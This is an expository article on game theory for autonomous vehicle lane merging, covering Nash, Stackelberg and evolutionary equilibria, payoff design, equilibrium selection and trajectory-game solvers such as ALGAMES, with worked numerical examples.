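# Evolutionary game dynamics, Nash equilibrium and Stackelberg equilibrium for interacting autonomous vehicles

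## A merge or lane change as a game between two vehicles

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. Merging onto a highway is one such decision. A driver can move into a gap safely if the car behind it eases off, but not if that car speeds up. Meanwhile, the driver of that car is trying to guess whether the other driver will merge. Software that drives a car has the same problem, because to choose its move it has to predict the other driver's, which depends in turn on what the software does.

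In a merge or lane change, each driver's best move depends on what the other does, and engineers have borrowed three ideas from game theory to handle this. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither driver would gain by changing only their own. A Stackelberg equilibrium describes what happens when one driver commits first and the other reacts. Evolutionary game theory models how driving habits spread through a population, without assuming that individual drivers reason about their choices. Researchers have built planners (the part of the driving software that picks manoeuvres) on all three ideas, but mostly haven't tested them on open roads. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 400 publications on driving with several cooperating vehicles and found that testing still happens largely in simulators and on fixed datasets.

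### Two cars and one gap

A merging vehicle comes down an on-ramp into an acceleration lane that runs beside the highway for a few hundred metres and then ends. In the nearest highway lane, a second car, the mainline vehicle, is approaching from behind the gap that the merging vehicle would take. The merging driver has to change lanes before the acceleration lane ends, preferably without losing speed, while the mainline driver would prefer to carry on as before. Their preferences can conflict because only one car can be in front, though neither driver wants to harm the other.

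Two vehicles have only seconds to negotiate a merge. Kang and Rakha (2020), in *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model*, simulated a 250 m acceleration lane, which a car covers in 15 seconds at 60 km/h and in 9 seconds at 100 km/h. The ramp lane in *Efficient and Safe Planner for Automated Driving on Ramps Considering Unsatisfication* (2025) is 180 m long, and the automated car starts at 22 m/s, so it has about 8 seconds. Collisions can happen sooner. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, put nine pairs of people in linked simulators with their cars on a collision course towards a merge point, where neither had right of way. The pairs collided in 28 of 990 trials, mostly between 4 and 6 seconds after they took control.

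Why not simply wait for a gap so large that nobody has to react? *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025) puts the required time headway, meaning the time between one highway car and the next, at

$$h = \tau + \frac{v_u}{\alpha} + \frac{v}{\alpha}$$

where $\tau$ is the response time, $v_u$ the cruising speed on the highway, $v$ the merging vehicle's own speed and $\alpha$ the hardest braking available. With a response time of 1 second, braking at 6 m/s², and speeds of 30 and 24 m/s, that comes to 10 seconds. On a lane that carries 1,800 vehicles an hour, a car passes every 2 seconds on average. The formula is cautious, and human drivers squeeze into much less, but on a busy road there will often be no comfortable gap unless somebody makes one. A merging vehicle that finds none may have to force its way in, and then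 everything depends on whether the highway traffic slows down.

Researchers have modelled merging as a game since at least 1999, when Kita published *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*. In Kita's model, the drivers of a merging car and a through car each forecast the other's action. Kita tested it on videotaped merges. Most earlier work had looked only at how through traffic affects the merging car. Kang and Rakha object that Kita's model unrealistically gives drivers perfect information and holds their speeds constant.

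### The merging game

*Classification by decomposition* (Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a game as a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of strategies. Here the players are the drivers of the two vehicles, whether human or automated. Each has two actions, Go and Yield. For the merging vehicle, Go means moving into the gap and Yield means staying in the acceleration lane to fall in behind. For the mainline vehicle, Go means holding speed or closing the gap, and Yield means easing off to open it. A payoff measures how good an outcome is for one player, taking into account everything that player cares about.

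The payoffs below define the merging game, which is the running example from here on. The first number in each cell is the merging vehicle's payoff, and the second is the mainline vehicle's.

| | Mainline vehicle: Go | Mainline vehicle: Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging vehicle: Go** | −10, −10 | 2, 0 |
| **Merging vehicle: Yield** | 0, 2 | −1, −1 |

If both vehicles go, the result is Conflict, meaning that at least one must brake hard or they collide. If one goes and the other yields, the vehicle that goes gets 2 for proceeding without delay, and the one that yields gets 0 because it loses only a moment. If both yield, each loses 1 because the mainline vehicle has slowed without letting the other in, the merging vehicle has used up part of its lane, and they still have to settle who goes first.

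A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff against a given action or strategy of the other player. If the mainline vehicle goes, the merging vehicle gets −10 from Go and 0 from Yield, so its best response is Yield. If the mainline vehicle yields, the merging vehicle gets 2 from Go and −1 from Yield, so its best response is Go. The table is symmetric, so each vehicle's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does.

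The trouble is that neither knows what the other will do. A mixed strategy is a rule that chooses among actions with fixed probabilities, and it can describe a driver who really does randomise or, more plausibly, the uncertainty of somebody watching that driver. Suppose the mainline vehicle goes with probability $p$. The merging vehicle can then expect

$$\text{Go: } -10p + 2(1-p) = 2 - 12p \qquad \text{Yield: } 0 \cdot p - 1(1-p) = p - 1$$

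At $p = 0.1$, Go is worth 0.8 and Yield −0.9, so the vehicle should go. At $p = 0.5$, Go is worth −4 and Yield −0.5, so it should yield.

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change the analysis. Changing the relative sizes of the differences between payoffs can change it, so two planners that rank all four outcomes in the same order can still drive quite differently. For example, if Conflict is worth −1,000 instead of −10, the best response to a known action stays the same, but at $p = 0.1$ the value of Go drops from 0.8 to about −98, and the merging vehicle should now wait.

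Giving each driver only two actions is also a simplification. Kang and Rakha give the merging driver three (change lanes now, wait for the mainline vehicle to pass, or overtake it and use the gap ahead) and the mainline driver two (yield or block), so the payoff matrix has six cells. They leave out the mainline driver's option of changing lanes, arguing that drivers who do so usually act before the encounter begins.

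### Chicken, and a difference from Chicken

Most readers who know some game theory will see Chicken in the table, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves first loses face. Biologists call it Hawk-Dove and use it to describe animals that contest a resource and can either escalate or back down. *Evolutionary games on graphs* treats the two games as mathematically equivalent.

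The merging game has the features that make Chicken hard: each player's best outcome requires the other to yield, the worst outcome for both occurs when neither yields, and the best response is always the opposite of the other player's action. The games differ in how they rank mutual yielding. In Chicken, mutual swerving is each player's second-best outcome, ahead of swerving alone. In the merging game, yielding alone has a payoff of 0 and mutual yielding has a payoff of −1, because a car that yields loses little if the other goes, but if both yield, they waste road space.

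Strictly speaking, this game is called Leader, a name associated with Rapoport (1967), *Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr*. If both players are being cautious, the one who decides to go helps both but gains more than the other. Böörs and colleagues list Leader and Chicken as separate standard games, and the distinction matters most when the same players meet repeatedly. Browning and Colman (2004), in *Evolution of coordinated alternating reciprocity in repeated dyadic games*, simulated the evolution of strategies for repeated games under mutation and recombination. The strategies evolved toward mutual cooperation in Chicken and toward taking turns in Leader.

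The arithmetic of the merging game points the same way. Two vehicles that alternate average 1 per encounter, while two that always yield get −1. Had mutual yielding paid 1.5, the game would have been a true Chicken and shared caution would have beaten turn-taking. Shirado (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, likewise describes merging onto an expressway as a coordination problem that people who meet more than once can solve by taking turns. (Two cars on a highway seldom meet again, so in practice turn-taking needs a rule that strangers share.)

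The difference matters less for a single encounter. A player's best response to Go or to Yield is the same in both games, so much of the theory of Chicken still applies. Whether real traffic has either structure is an empirical question, and Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, rarely found Chicken in recorded lane changes.

### Where the payoffs come from

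Designers build payoffs from quantities that a car can sense or predict, usually travel time, comfort and safety. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) describes functions that reward a vehicle for keeping its speed and penalise sudden braking, short following distances and collision risk. In its illustrative merging table, a vehicle gets 2 for yielding and 1 for accelerating if the other vehicle merges early, and 5 and 3 if it merges late. Yielding has the higher payoff in both cases, so it is a dominant action. A vehicle with a dominant action can choose it without considering what the other will do, so a merge does not always require strategic reasoning.

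Kang and Rakha show how the payoffs follow from the physical situation. Their safety term uses the headway $h$ and the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. When the mainline vehicle is the faster of the two, the term is

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh\left(\frac{TTC}{t_S} - 1\right) + \tanh\left(\frac{h}{t_S} - 1\right)\right]$$

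Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and $t_S$ is a safe headway, equal to 3 seconds or the time left before the acceleration lane ends, whichever is shorter. The mainline driver's safety payoff is $A$ for yielding and $-A$ for blocking.

For example, if the mainline vehicle travels at 30 m/s and the merging vehicle, which is 5 m long, travels at 25 m/s, the better choice depends on the distance between them. When their front bumpers are 65 m apart, TTC is 12 seconds, headway is about 2.2 seconds, and $A$ is 0.36, so yielding looks better. When they are 20 m apart, TTC is 3 seconds, headway is about 0.7 seconds, and $A$ is −0.33. Blocking now looks better for the same driver, because yielding would mean braking hard for a car that is already too close.

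The merging driver gets an extra term that rises from 0 towards 1 as the remaining lane shrinks below a safe distance, which favours changing lane late over not changing at all. Kang and Rakha fitted weights for these terms to 685 observations from a Los Angeles freeway, then correctly predicted about 86% of another 819. That is a good score, but some combinations of actions were scarce in the data, and a model can do well on such data by predicting the common outcome.

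Models can also include the drivers' temperament. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (Yoo and Langari, 2020) adds a lane-change term equal to the distance to the competing car, minus the closing speed times a prediction time, minus the room that the manoeuvre takes up. Aggressive drivers have a shorter prediction time. With 40 m of distance, a closing speed of 8 m/s and 10 m of room, a cautious driver who looks 5 seconds ahead gets −10, and an aggressive one who looks 2 seconds ahead gets 14. Yoo and Langari also let each driver keep a private payoff table, so two drivers in the same encounter may in effect be playing different games. The merging game optimistically assumes that both vehicles know the whole table.

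The payoffs in that table are for a tight gap. If the gap is long enough for both cars to go with only light braking, the Conflict payoff can be raised to 1, which makes Go dominant for both. If the gap is tight but the merging vehicle is in the last few metres of its lane, its payoff for yielding to a mainline vehicle that goes can be lowered from 0 to −12. Go is then dominant for the merging vehicle (−10 beats −12, and 2 beats −1), and the mainline vehicle's best response is to yield. Setting that payoff to −12 ranks Conflict above a stop at the end of the ramp, so a designer should use it only if they intend that ranking.

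The simulator experiment suggests that evenly matched merges are a fairly narrow case. Siebinga and colleagues varied the starting positions and speeds in 11 ways. In five of these conditions, the same vehicle went first in every collision-free trial, whichever pair was driving. The outcome split almost evenly only when neither driver had an advantage. That condition also had the most collisions, 5 in 90 trials, though the counts are too small to support a firm conclusion. The symmetric merging game is best treated as a model of these near-ties, where position and speed do not determine who goes first. Researchers still use a simplified merge of this kind as a test bed. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) compares language models with human drivers on who merges first and how often they collide.

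### Manoeuvres or whole paths

The games so far have been matrix games, in which each player chooses once from a few named manoeuvres and a table gives the payoffs. In a trajectory game, a player's action is a whole path, with a position and speed for every moment of the next several seconds. Each vehicle $i$ chooses its sequence of accelerations and steering inputs $u_i$ to minimise a cost $J_i(u_1, u_2)$, which adds up penalties for lost speed, harsh inputs and closeness to the other car along the path. The problem is a game because each vehicle's cost depends on both sequences.

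Modelling each car's choice as a trajectory is more realistic than using a single action such as "Yield", which can mean anything from lifting a foot off the accelerator to an emergency stop. It also makes the game much larger. If each car chooses among three accelerations every half second for five seconds, it has 59,049 possible paths, and the full table for two cars would have about 3.5 billion cells. Trajectory planners therefore search or optimise rather than write the table out.

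Many designs divide the work between the game and another method. Yoo and Langari use the game only to choose a lane and leave the path to a separate controller. *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2023) combines game theory with search-based planning. Kang and Rakha keep the matrix game but solve it again every half second, carrying past payoffs forward so that the decision doesn't switch back and forth between merging and waiting.

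Human drivers fit neither model exactly. Siebinga and colleagues found that their participants held a constant acceleration for a while, then changed it abruptly. Someone continuously optimising a path would not drive this way. In most trials without a collision, the two drivers had also chosen compatible plans from the start, one speeding up as the other slowed. Each pair had 110 trials together, which must have helped. They conclude that game theory is better suited to rational agents, such as vehicles that communicate with each other, than to predicting people. That is encouraging for applying it to two autonomous vehicles, as long as both planners work the way the theory assumes.

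The payoff table alone does not determine which vehicle goes first. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that is stable between two players who reason about each other. A Stackelberg equilibrium describes what both vehicles will do when one commits first, for example by starting to cross the lane marking while the other can still react. Evolutionary stability describes which habits of going or yielding last in a population of vehicles where habits with higher payoffs spread.

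## Nash equilibrium: each vehicle's plan is a best response to the other's

In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to what the others are doing, so nobody gains by changing only their own. Write $s_i$ for player $i$'s strategy, $s_{-i}$ for everyone else's and $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff. The strategies $s^*$ form a Nash equilibrium if

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } s_i$$

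A pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium if each vehicle's plan is a best response to the other's. This definition doesn't explain how two drivers would arrive at such a pair, and the outcome need not be fair, efficient or unique. In the merging game, three different outcomes satisfy this condition.

### Three equilibria in the merging game

Two of the Nash equilibria are the cells of the payoff table in which exactly one vehicle goes, since each vehicle's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does. The other two cells are not equilibria, because when both vehicles go or both yield, either vehicle would gain by switching.

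These two equilibria are pure, meaning that each vehicle takes one action for certain. The remaining equilibrium is mixed. A vehicle will randomise only if its two actions have the same expected payoff, because otherwise it would do better to take the better one every time. If the other vehicle goes with probability $p$, Go is worth $2 - 12p$ and Yield is worth $p - 1$. Setting them equal gives

$$2 - 12p = p - 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{3}{13} \approx 0.23$$

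The game is symmetric, so in this equilibrium both vehicles go with probability 3/13, independently of each other.

| Outcome in the mixed equilibrium | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both go (Conflict) | 9/169, or 5.3% |
| One goes, the other yields | 60/169, or 35.5% |
| Both yield | 100/169, or 59.2% |

In the mixed equilibrium, each vehicle's expected payoff is $3/13 - 1 = -10/13$, or about −0.77, for a total of about −1.54. In either pure equilibrium, the total is 2 and the vehicle that yields gets 0, so each vehicle does better in either pure equilibrium than in the mixed one.

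The conflict rate is close to the collision rate Siebinga and colleagues saw when neither driver had an advantage (5 collisions in 90 trials). This is a coincidence, because the payoffs here are invented and Conflict also includes hard braking.

The way the mixed equilibrium changes with the payoffs is a better reason to doubt that drivers play it. Suppose the merging vehicle is running out of road, so that yielding to a car that goes is now worth −5 to it instead of 0. Go is still worth $2 - 12p$ to it, but Yield is now worth $-1 - 4p$, so it is indifferent between them at $p = 3/8$. The mainline vehicle therefore goes more often than before, while the merging vehicle goes exactly as often, because each vehicle's probability has to keep the other one indifferent. Few drivers would block a car more often because it was running out of lane.

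The number 3/13 is also a threshold for any merging driver who is unsure what the mainline vehicle will do. Go is the better action only if the chance that the mainline vehicle goes is below this threshold, so the driver should be at least 77% confident that it will yield.

### When two planners choose different equilibria

The two pure equilibria are mirror images with the same total payoff, so nothing in the table favours one over the other. Equilibrium selection is the problem of deciding which one to expect. It matters on the road because the merging and mainline vehicles can crash even when both their planners solve the game correctly. If each planner computes the equilibrium in which its own vehicle goes first, both vehicles go. If each computes the one in which the other vehicle goes first, both yield, and the game starts again with less lane left.

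*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 simulated runs of each pairing of strategies in a narrow passage where one of two cars has to pull aside. The cars always succeeded when both were committed to the same equilibrium and always failed when they were committed to different ones. When both followed a rule giving priority to the car nearer the conflict area, they succeeded 76% of the time. If they were almost equally near, noise and delay could lead them to opposite conclusions about which was nearer.

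Installing the same software in both cars doesn't solve the problem either. In a perfectly symmetric encounter, two copies of a deterministic planner make the same choice, but the situation requires different ones. Qi and colleagues cite news reports of automated vehicles from the same company blocking one another at narrow intersections and in parking lots.

One remedy is to watch the other car and work out which equilibrium it is playing. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, did this for a robot moving among people in an open space. The equilibrium their solver finds depends on its starting guess, so they run it from many random guesses. With two players they found two kinds of equilibrium, one for each order of passing. With three players they found eight kinds: six orders of passing, and two in which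 everybody circles the middle in the same direction.

The robot treats each equilibrium as a hypothesis $k$ with a weight $w_k$. At every time step it predicts where everyone would be under that hypothesis, $\hat{x}^{(k)}$, compares this with the observed positions $x$, and updates

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k \cdot p(x \mid \hat{x}^{(k)})$$

where $p$ is a normal distribution around the prediction. It then plays its own part in the equilibrium with the highest weight.

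Suppose a merging vehicle initially gives each pure equilibrium a 50% chance. By now, the mainline vehicle should have slowed to 28 m/s if it is yielding, or still be at 30 m/s if it is going. The merging vehicle measures 29.5 m/s, with a standard error of 1 m/s. The likelihoods of this reading under yielding and going are in the ratio 0.32 to 0.88, so the chance that the mainline vehicle is going rises to 73%. A second, independent reading with the same likelihood ratio raises it to 88%. Both probabilities are far above 3/13, so the merging vehicle should yield.

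Across 100 simulations with three players, this inference lowered the costs of all three compared with a robot that stuck to a randomly chosen equilibrium. The result is encouraging, but the "humans" were simulated players who followed an equilibrium from the robot's own solver, and Peters and colleagues assumed that the humans had already agreed among themselves. The robot only had to follow their choice of equilibrium, but if two automated cars both try to follow, there may be no choice for either to follow. The method also slows down with more players. With five, updating all 150 hypotheses took almost 20 seconds, although the average step took 3.2 seconds because many hypotheses merged or dropped out.

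Later methods are designed to avoid committing to one equilibrium too early. *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2023) describes a planner that computes a tree of trajectories. The first segment must be safe whichever equilibrium the other cars are playing, and the plan then branches into one continuation for each equilibrium. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) describes a chase in which the pursuer's planner predicts that the evader will turn right, while the evader's planner has chosen left. It addresses this by repeating the equilibrium computation several times so that the planner considers more than one possibility.

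In the method of Qi and colleagues, each car keeps every pure equilibrium available and has an "opinion", a number whose sign indicates which role it is leaning towards. It estimates the other car's opinion from that car's motion and moves its own towards the complementary role. A neutral opinion is unstable, so any small difference between the cars grows until they have taken opposite roles. The method succeeded in all 100 runs against every type of opponent, including a copy of itself, though each copy drew its own random bias, which gave the method a difference to amplify. It also produced a safe merge in every trial of a simulated on-ramp. The guarantee covers only two vehicles with a two-way choice, and it requires the other car to be willing to play one of the equilibria, which an inattentive driver might not be.

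Even when agents agree on an equilibrium and play it, it may be bad for the group. For agents in this position, Probine et al. (2026) ask when coordination is most valuable in *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?*

### Equilibria over whole paths

When each vehicle chooses a whole path, the definition stays the same, with costs in place of payoffs. If $U_i$ is vehicle $i$'s plan and $J_i$ its cost, then at an equilibrium $J_i(U_i^*, U_{-i}^*) \le J_i(U_i, U_{-i}^*)$ for every other feasible plan $U_i$. However, the equilibrium can depend on what counts as a plan.

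An open-loop strategy is a schedule of acceleration and steering that depends only on the starting situation and the time. A feedback strategy is a rule that maps the current positions and speeds of all the vehicles to an action. Suppose a merging driver considers edging over the lane marking. In an open-loop equilibrium, the driver evaluates that change while holding the mainline vehicle's schedule fixed, so edging over can't make it brake. In a feedback equilibrium, the driver holds the mainline vehicle's rule fixed, and if that rule is to brake for an encroaching car, edging over may benefit the driver. The same payoffs can therefore give different equilibria, depending on which type of strategy the vehicles use.

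ALGAMES is the standard historical example of an open-loop solver. Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester introduced it in *ALGAMES* (2019) and tested it further in a journal version (2021). They chose Nash over Stackelberg equilibrium partly because they found that an open-loop Stackelberg leader could be overly aggressive. They re-solve the open-loop game about 69 times a second in a three-car merge and carry out only the beginning of each plan. This lets the car respond to surprises, but each plan still treats the other cars' schedules as fixed. Peters and colleagues and *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) compute feedback strategies instead.

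#### Shared collision constraints

Two cars can't occupy the same space, so the paths open to one depend on the path of the other. The ordinary definition of Nash equilibrium assumes that each player's options are independent of the others' choices, but *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that this is rarely true in traffic. In a generalized Nash equilibrium, which drops that assumption, no player can lower its cost by switching to another plan that is feasible given the others' plans.

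This can create a range of equilibria. Suppose two cars need 10 more metres between them. The front car can move up by $a$ metres and wants to minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2$, while the rear car can drop back by $b$ metres and wants to minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}b^2$. They need $a + b \ge 10$. If the rear car drops back 3 metres, the front car has to move up 7 and has no reason to move further. If the rear car drops back 10, the front car does not move up at all. Every split of the 10 metres is an equilibrium, including those in which one car makes the whole adjustment. Le Cleac'h and colleagues found such a range in a simulated three-car scenario, where they could move continuously from equilibria that favour one vehicle to equilibria that favour another.

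ALGAMES picks one point from this range. It gives each collision constraint a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and uses the same weight for both cars. In the example, equal weights give $a = b = 5$. Le Cleac'h and colleagues interpret this as a kind of fairness, though it doesn't mean equal effort. If the front car's penalty for moving is four times as large ($2a^2$), equal weights require $4a = b$, so the front car moves 2 metres and the rear car moves 8.

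#### Local equilibria and the initial guess

ALGAMES uses Newton's method to solve the conditions that must hold at an equilibrium: each car's cost has zero slope with respect to its own plan, allowing for the constraints, and the motion obeys the vehicle's physics. Newton's method improves an initial guess step by step, so it tends to end at a solution near that guess. At best this is a local equilibrium, in which no car can gain from a *small* change of path. Merging behind the mainline vehicle can be a local equilibrium even if the merging vehicle would do better in front, because the paths in between collide with the mainline vehicle.

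Le Cleac'h and colleagues started the ALGAMES solver from 20 random guesses in one merge, and it converged to two different solutions, one with the merging car in front and one with it behind. They also tested two cars planning separately, each with its own copy of ALGAMES and a deliberately different initial guess. At first the cars disagreed about what would happen in a third of the 100 runs, but after repeated replanning they disagreed in only 2. They suggest that cars can come to agree when one of the equilibria stops being physically possible. In the runs where the cars still disagreed, each typically held to its own equilibrium.

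ALGAMES was fast for its time, solving a three-car merge in 89 milliseconds against 197 for the earlier solver iLQGames, though it was no faster with four cars (860 against 705). More recent solvers have improved on both its speed and its reliability. Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, point out that a car's plan may not minimise its cost even where the slope of that cost is zero. For example, the slope may be zero for a car heading for the exact centre of an obstacle, although swerving either way would be better. Their solver also checks the curvature and moves away from many such points, but the equilibria it certifies are still local. In simulated merges with up to ten random restarts, its solutions passed this check 100% of the time for two to seven vehicles and 98% for eight, and it was faster than both ALGAMES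 and iLQGames.

Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, aim for global equilibria instead. They search a graph of possible joint paths and reject a candidate if a second search finds a cheaper path that one car could take alone. Among the equilibria that remain, they pick the one that minimises a weighted sum of the cars' costs. If both cars use the same weights and there is a single best equilibrium, this also determines which car goes first. Solving took from a few milliseconds to almost nine minutes, depending on the map and the number of cars. The check compares only paths that end in the same place at the same time, so it doesn't test whether a car that waited could have lowered its cost by ending up in front.

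### Are Nash planners selfish and over-cautious?

A Nash planner need not be selfish. Each vehicle minimises its own cost, but the definition places no limits on what that cost includes. Suppose each vehicle in the merging game gave the other's payoff the same weight as its own. Each would then get −20 from Conflict, 2 if exactly one goes, and −2 if both yield. The game would still have the same two pure equilibria and a mixed one, in which each vehicle goes with probability 2/13. In the mixed equilibrium both vehicles yield 72% of the time, so they can still get stuck at the merge.

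The pure equilibria of the original game have a combined payoff of 2, the highest in the table, so self-interest does not lower the total there, but it can with other payoffs. If the mainline vehicle is a loaded truck that loses 4 by yielding, the outcome in which the merging car cuts in and the truck brakes is still an equilibrium, because the truck gets −4 by braking and −10 by not braking. The combined payoff is then −2, while letting the truck go first would give 2. Nash equilibrium can therefore permit an outcome with a lower combined payoff, and avoiding it requires a different payoff function or a rule for choosing among equilibria.

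The conflict of interest in a merge also depends on the cost function the designer chooses. *PDO-Split* (Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras, 2026) divides a game into a part in which the vehicles' incentives align and a part in which they compete. The ratio of the competing part to the aligned part averaged about 0.00000004 in simulated highway merges and 0.0002 in car racing, roughly 5,000 times as much. However, the cost function for merging mostly rewards staying in lane, keeping speed and driving smoothly, with only a small bonus for being ahead. The result describes that cost function, and real drivers might care much more about being ahead.

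In the best-known test, however, a Nash planner was less cautious than one that ignored how other cars react. Le Cleac'h and colleagues simulated a merge onto a crowded highway from 100 starting positions, comparing ALGAMES with a planner that assumed the other cars would hold a constant speed and treated their predicted paths as fixed obstacles. That planner found no safe gap in 85% of runs and waited for all the traffic to pass, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem. With ALGAMES, the car merged into the traffic in 96% of runs. The baseline is weak, and the highway cars in the ALGAMES runs appear to have made room as the game predicted, so the experiment didn't test what happens when they don't. Still, the baseline planner froze because it assumed nobody would react, and a Nash planner doesn't assume that.

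A Nash planner can easily be made cautious. Engle and colleagues simulated a merge across three lanes and produced results ranging from an aggressive merge to one they label "over-cautious" by changing the merging car's priority and the penalty for being close to other cars. The merging game is also sensitive to its payoffs. If Conflict is worth −1,000 instead of −10, the pure equilibria don't change, but a driver who is uncertain about the other car becomes more cautious. The driver now needs to be 99.7% confident that the other car will yield before going, and in the mixed equilibrium both vehicles yield more than 99% of the time.

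A planner that relies on Nash equilibrium risks being overconfident. If it computes an equilibrium in which the other car yields and then plays its own part, it is relying on the other driver to be rational, to have roughly the payoffs it assumes, and to have settled on the same equilibrium. Hu and colleagues list strong rationality assumptions among the main limits of Nash equilibrium in driving. In the merging game, a vehicle that goes because it expects the other to yield gets 2 if the other does yield and −10 if it doesn't.

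## Stackelberg equilibrium: one vehicle commits first

A merging vehicle risks a collision if it goes and the mainline driver goes too. If the merging vehicle can move first, visibly and in a way that it can't easily undo, the mainline driver no longer has to guess what it will do, and the sensible response is to yield. Game theorists model this with a leader, which commits to a strategy, and a follower, which observes that strategy and plays a best response. The leader chooses its strategy with that response in mind. The outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed competing firms this way in 1934.

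Write $a_L$ and $a_F$ for the two players' actions and $u_L$ and $u_F$ for their payoffs. Then

$$BR(a_L) = \arg\max_{a_F} u_F(a_L, a_F) \qquad\qquad a_L^* = \arg\max_{a_L} u_L\big(a_L, BR(a_L)\big)$$

The optimisation is nested, because the leader must solve the follower's problem before it can evaluate any of its own actions. Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, built a controller for small robot cars that does this by brute force. For each acceleration the leader might choose, it predicts both cars' motion over the next 1.5 seconds, finds the reply that minimises the follower's cost, and records the leader's resulting cost. The leader then picks the acceleration with the lowest cost.

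The definition is incomplete when the follower has two equally good replies. Suppose the mainline vehicle has a car so close behind it that braking would be as bad for it as Conflict, −10 either way. If the merging vehicle goes, the mainline vehicle is indifferent between its replies. An optimistic leader assumes the follower will choose the reply that is better for the leader, so it expects 2 from going and goes. A pessimistic leader assumes the follower will choose the worse one, so it expects −10 from going and 0 from yielding, and yields. Kataria and colleagues state the optimistic rule, known as strong Stackelberg equilibrium, although their pseudocode keeps the first best reply it finds. *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) and *A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging* (Yoo and Langari, 2020) use the pessimistic rule. Yoo and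 Langari add that a leader with several equally good choices should take the safer one. The pessimistic rule seems better for roads, where wrongly expecting a favorable reply can lead to a crash.

### Commitment in the merging game

Suppose the merging vehicle leads. If it commits to Go, the mainline vehicle's best response is Yield, and the leader gets 2. If it commits to Yield, the mainline vehicle goes, and the leader gets 0. The merging vehicle therefore commits to Go, and the mainline vehicle gets 0. If the mainline vehicle leads instead, by the same reasoning it goes and gets 2, and the merging vehicle yields and gets 0.

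Each of these outcomes is also one of the two pure Nash equilibria. The follower plays a best response by definition, and the leader wouldn't change its action after seeing the reply, because against a vehicle that yields, it gets 2 by going and −1 by yielding. In this game, commitment only determines which of the existing equilibria the vehicles play. Randomising wouldn't help the leader, because 2 is already the highest payoff in the table.

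### When a leader can beat every Nash equilibrium

In other games a leader can do better than that, but only by committing to a strategy that it would want to abandon once the follower had replied. In the following variant, the gap is large enough for the merging vehicle to enter if the mainline vehicle holds its speed, but the mainline vehicle can close it by speeding up, which uses more fuel and makes the ride less comfortable. The merging vehicle's payoff is listed first, as before.

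| | Mainline vehicle: hold speed | Mainline vehicle: speed up |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging vehicle: Go** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |
| **Merging vehicle: Yield** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

Holding speed is better for the mainline vehicle whatever the merging vehicle does. The merging vehicle can infer this, so in the only Nash equilibrium it goes and the mainline vehicle gets 0. But if the mainline vehicle can commit first to speeding up, the merging vehicle yields and the mainline vehicle gets 1. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because if the merging vehicle is going to yield, the mainline vehicle does better by holding its speed and getting 2.

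The mainline vehicle can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. If it speeds up with probability $r$, the merging vehicle's expected payoff from going is $2(1-r) - 10r = 2 - 12r$, which is no better than yielding once $r$ reaches 1/6. At $r = 1/6$ the merging vehicle is indifferent, and if it yields, the mainline vehicle's average payoff is $\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 1 \approx 1.83$. The tie rule hardly matters, because the mainline vehicle can make yielding strictly better by speeding up very slightly more often.

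Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that unless a game has ties of an unusual kind, the leader has a single equilibrium payoff, which is at least as high as its payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. It is also at least as high as the leader's payoff in any correlated equilibrium, where the players act on a shared signal such as a traffic light. Their later article, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), also covers games with such ties. The guarantee depends on the leader being able to commit to a mixed strategy. A car trying to shake off a pursuer, for example, wants to be unpredictable and gains nothing by announcing one definite turn.

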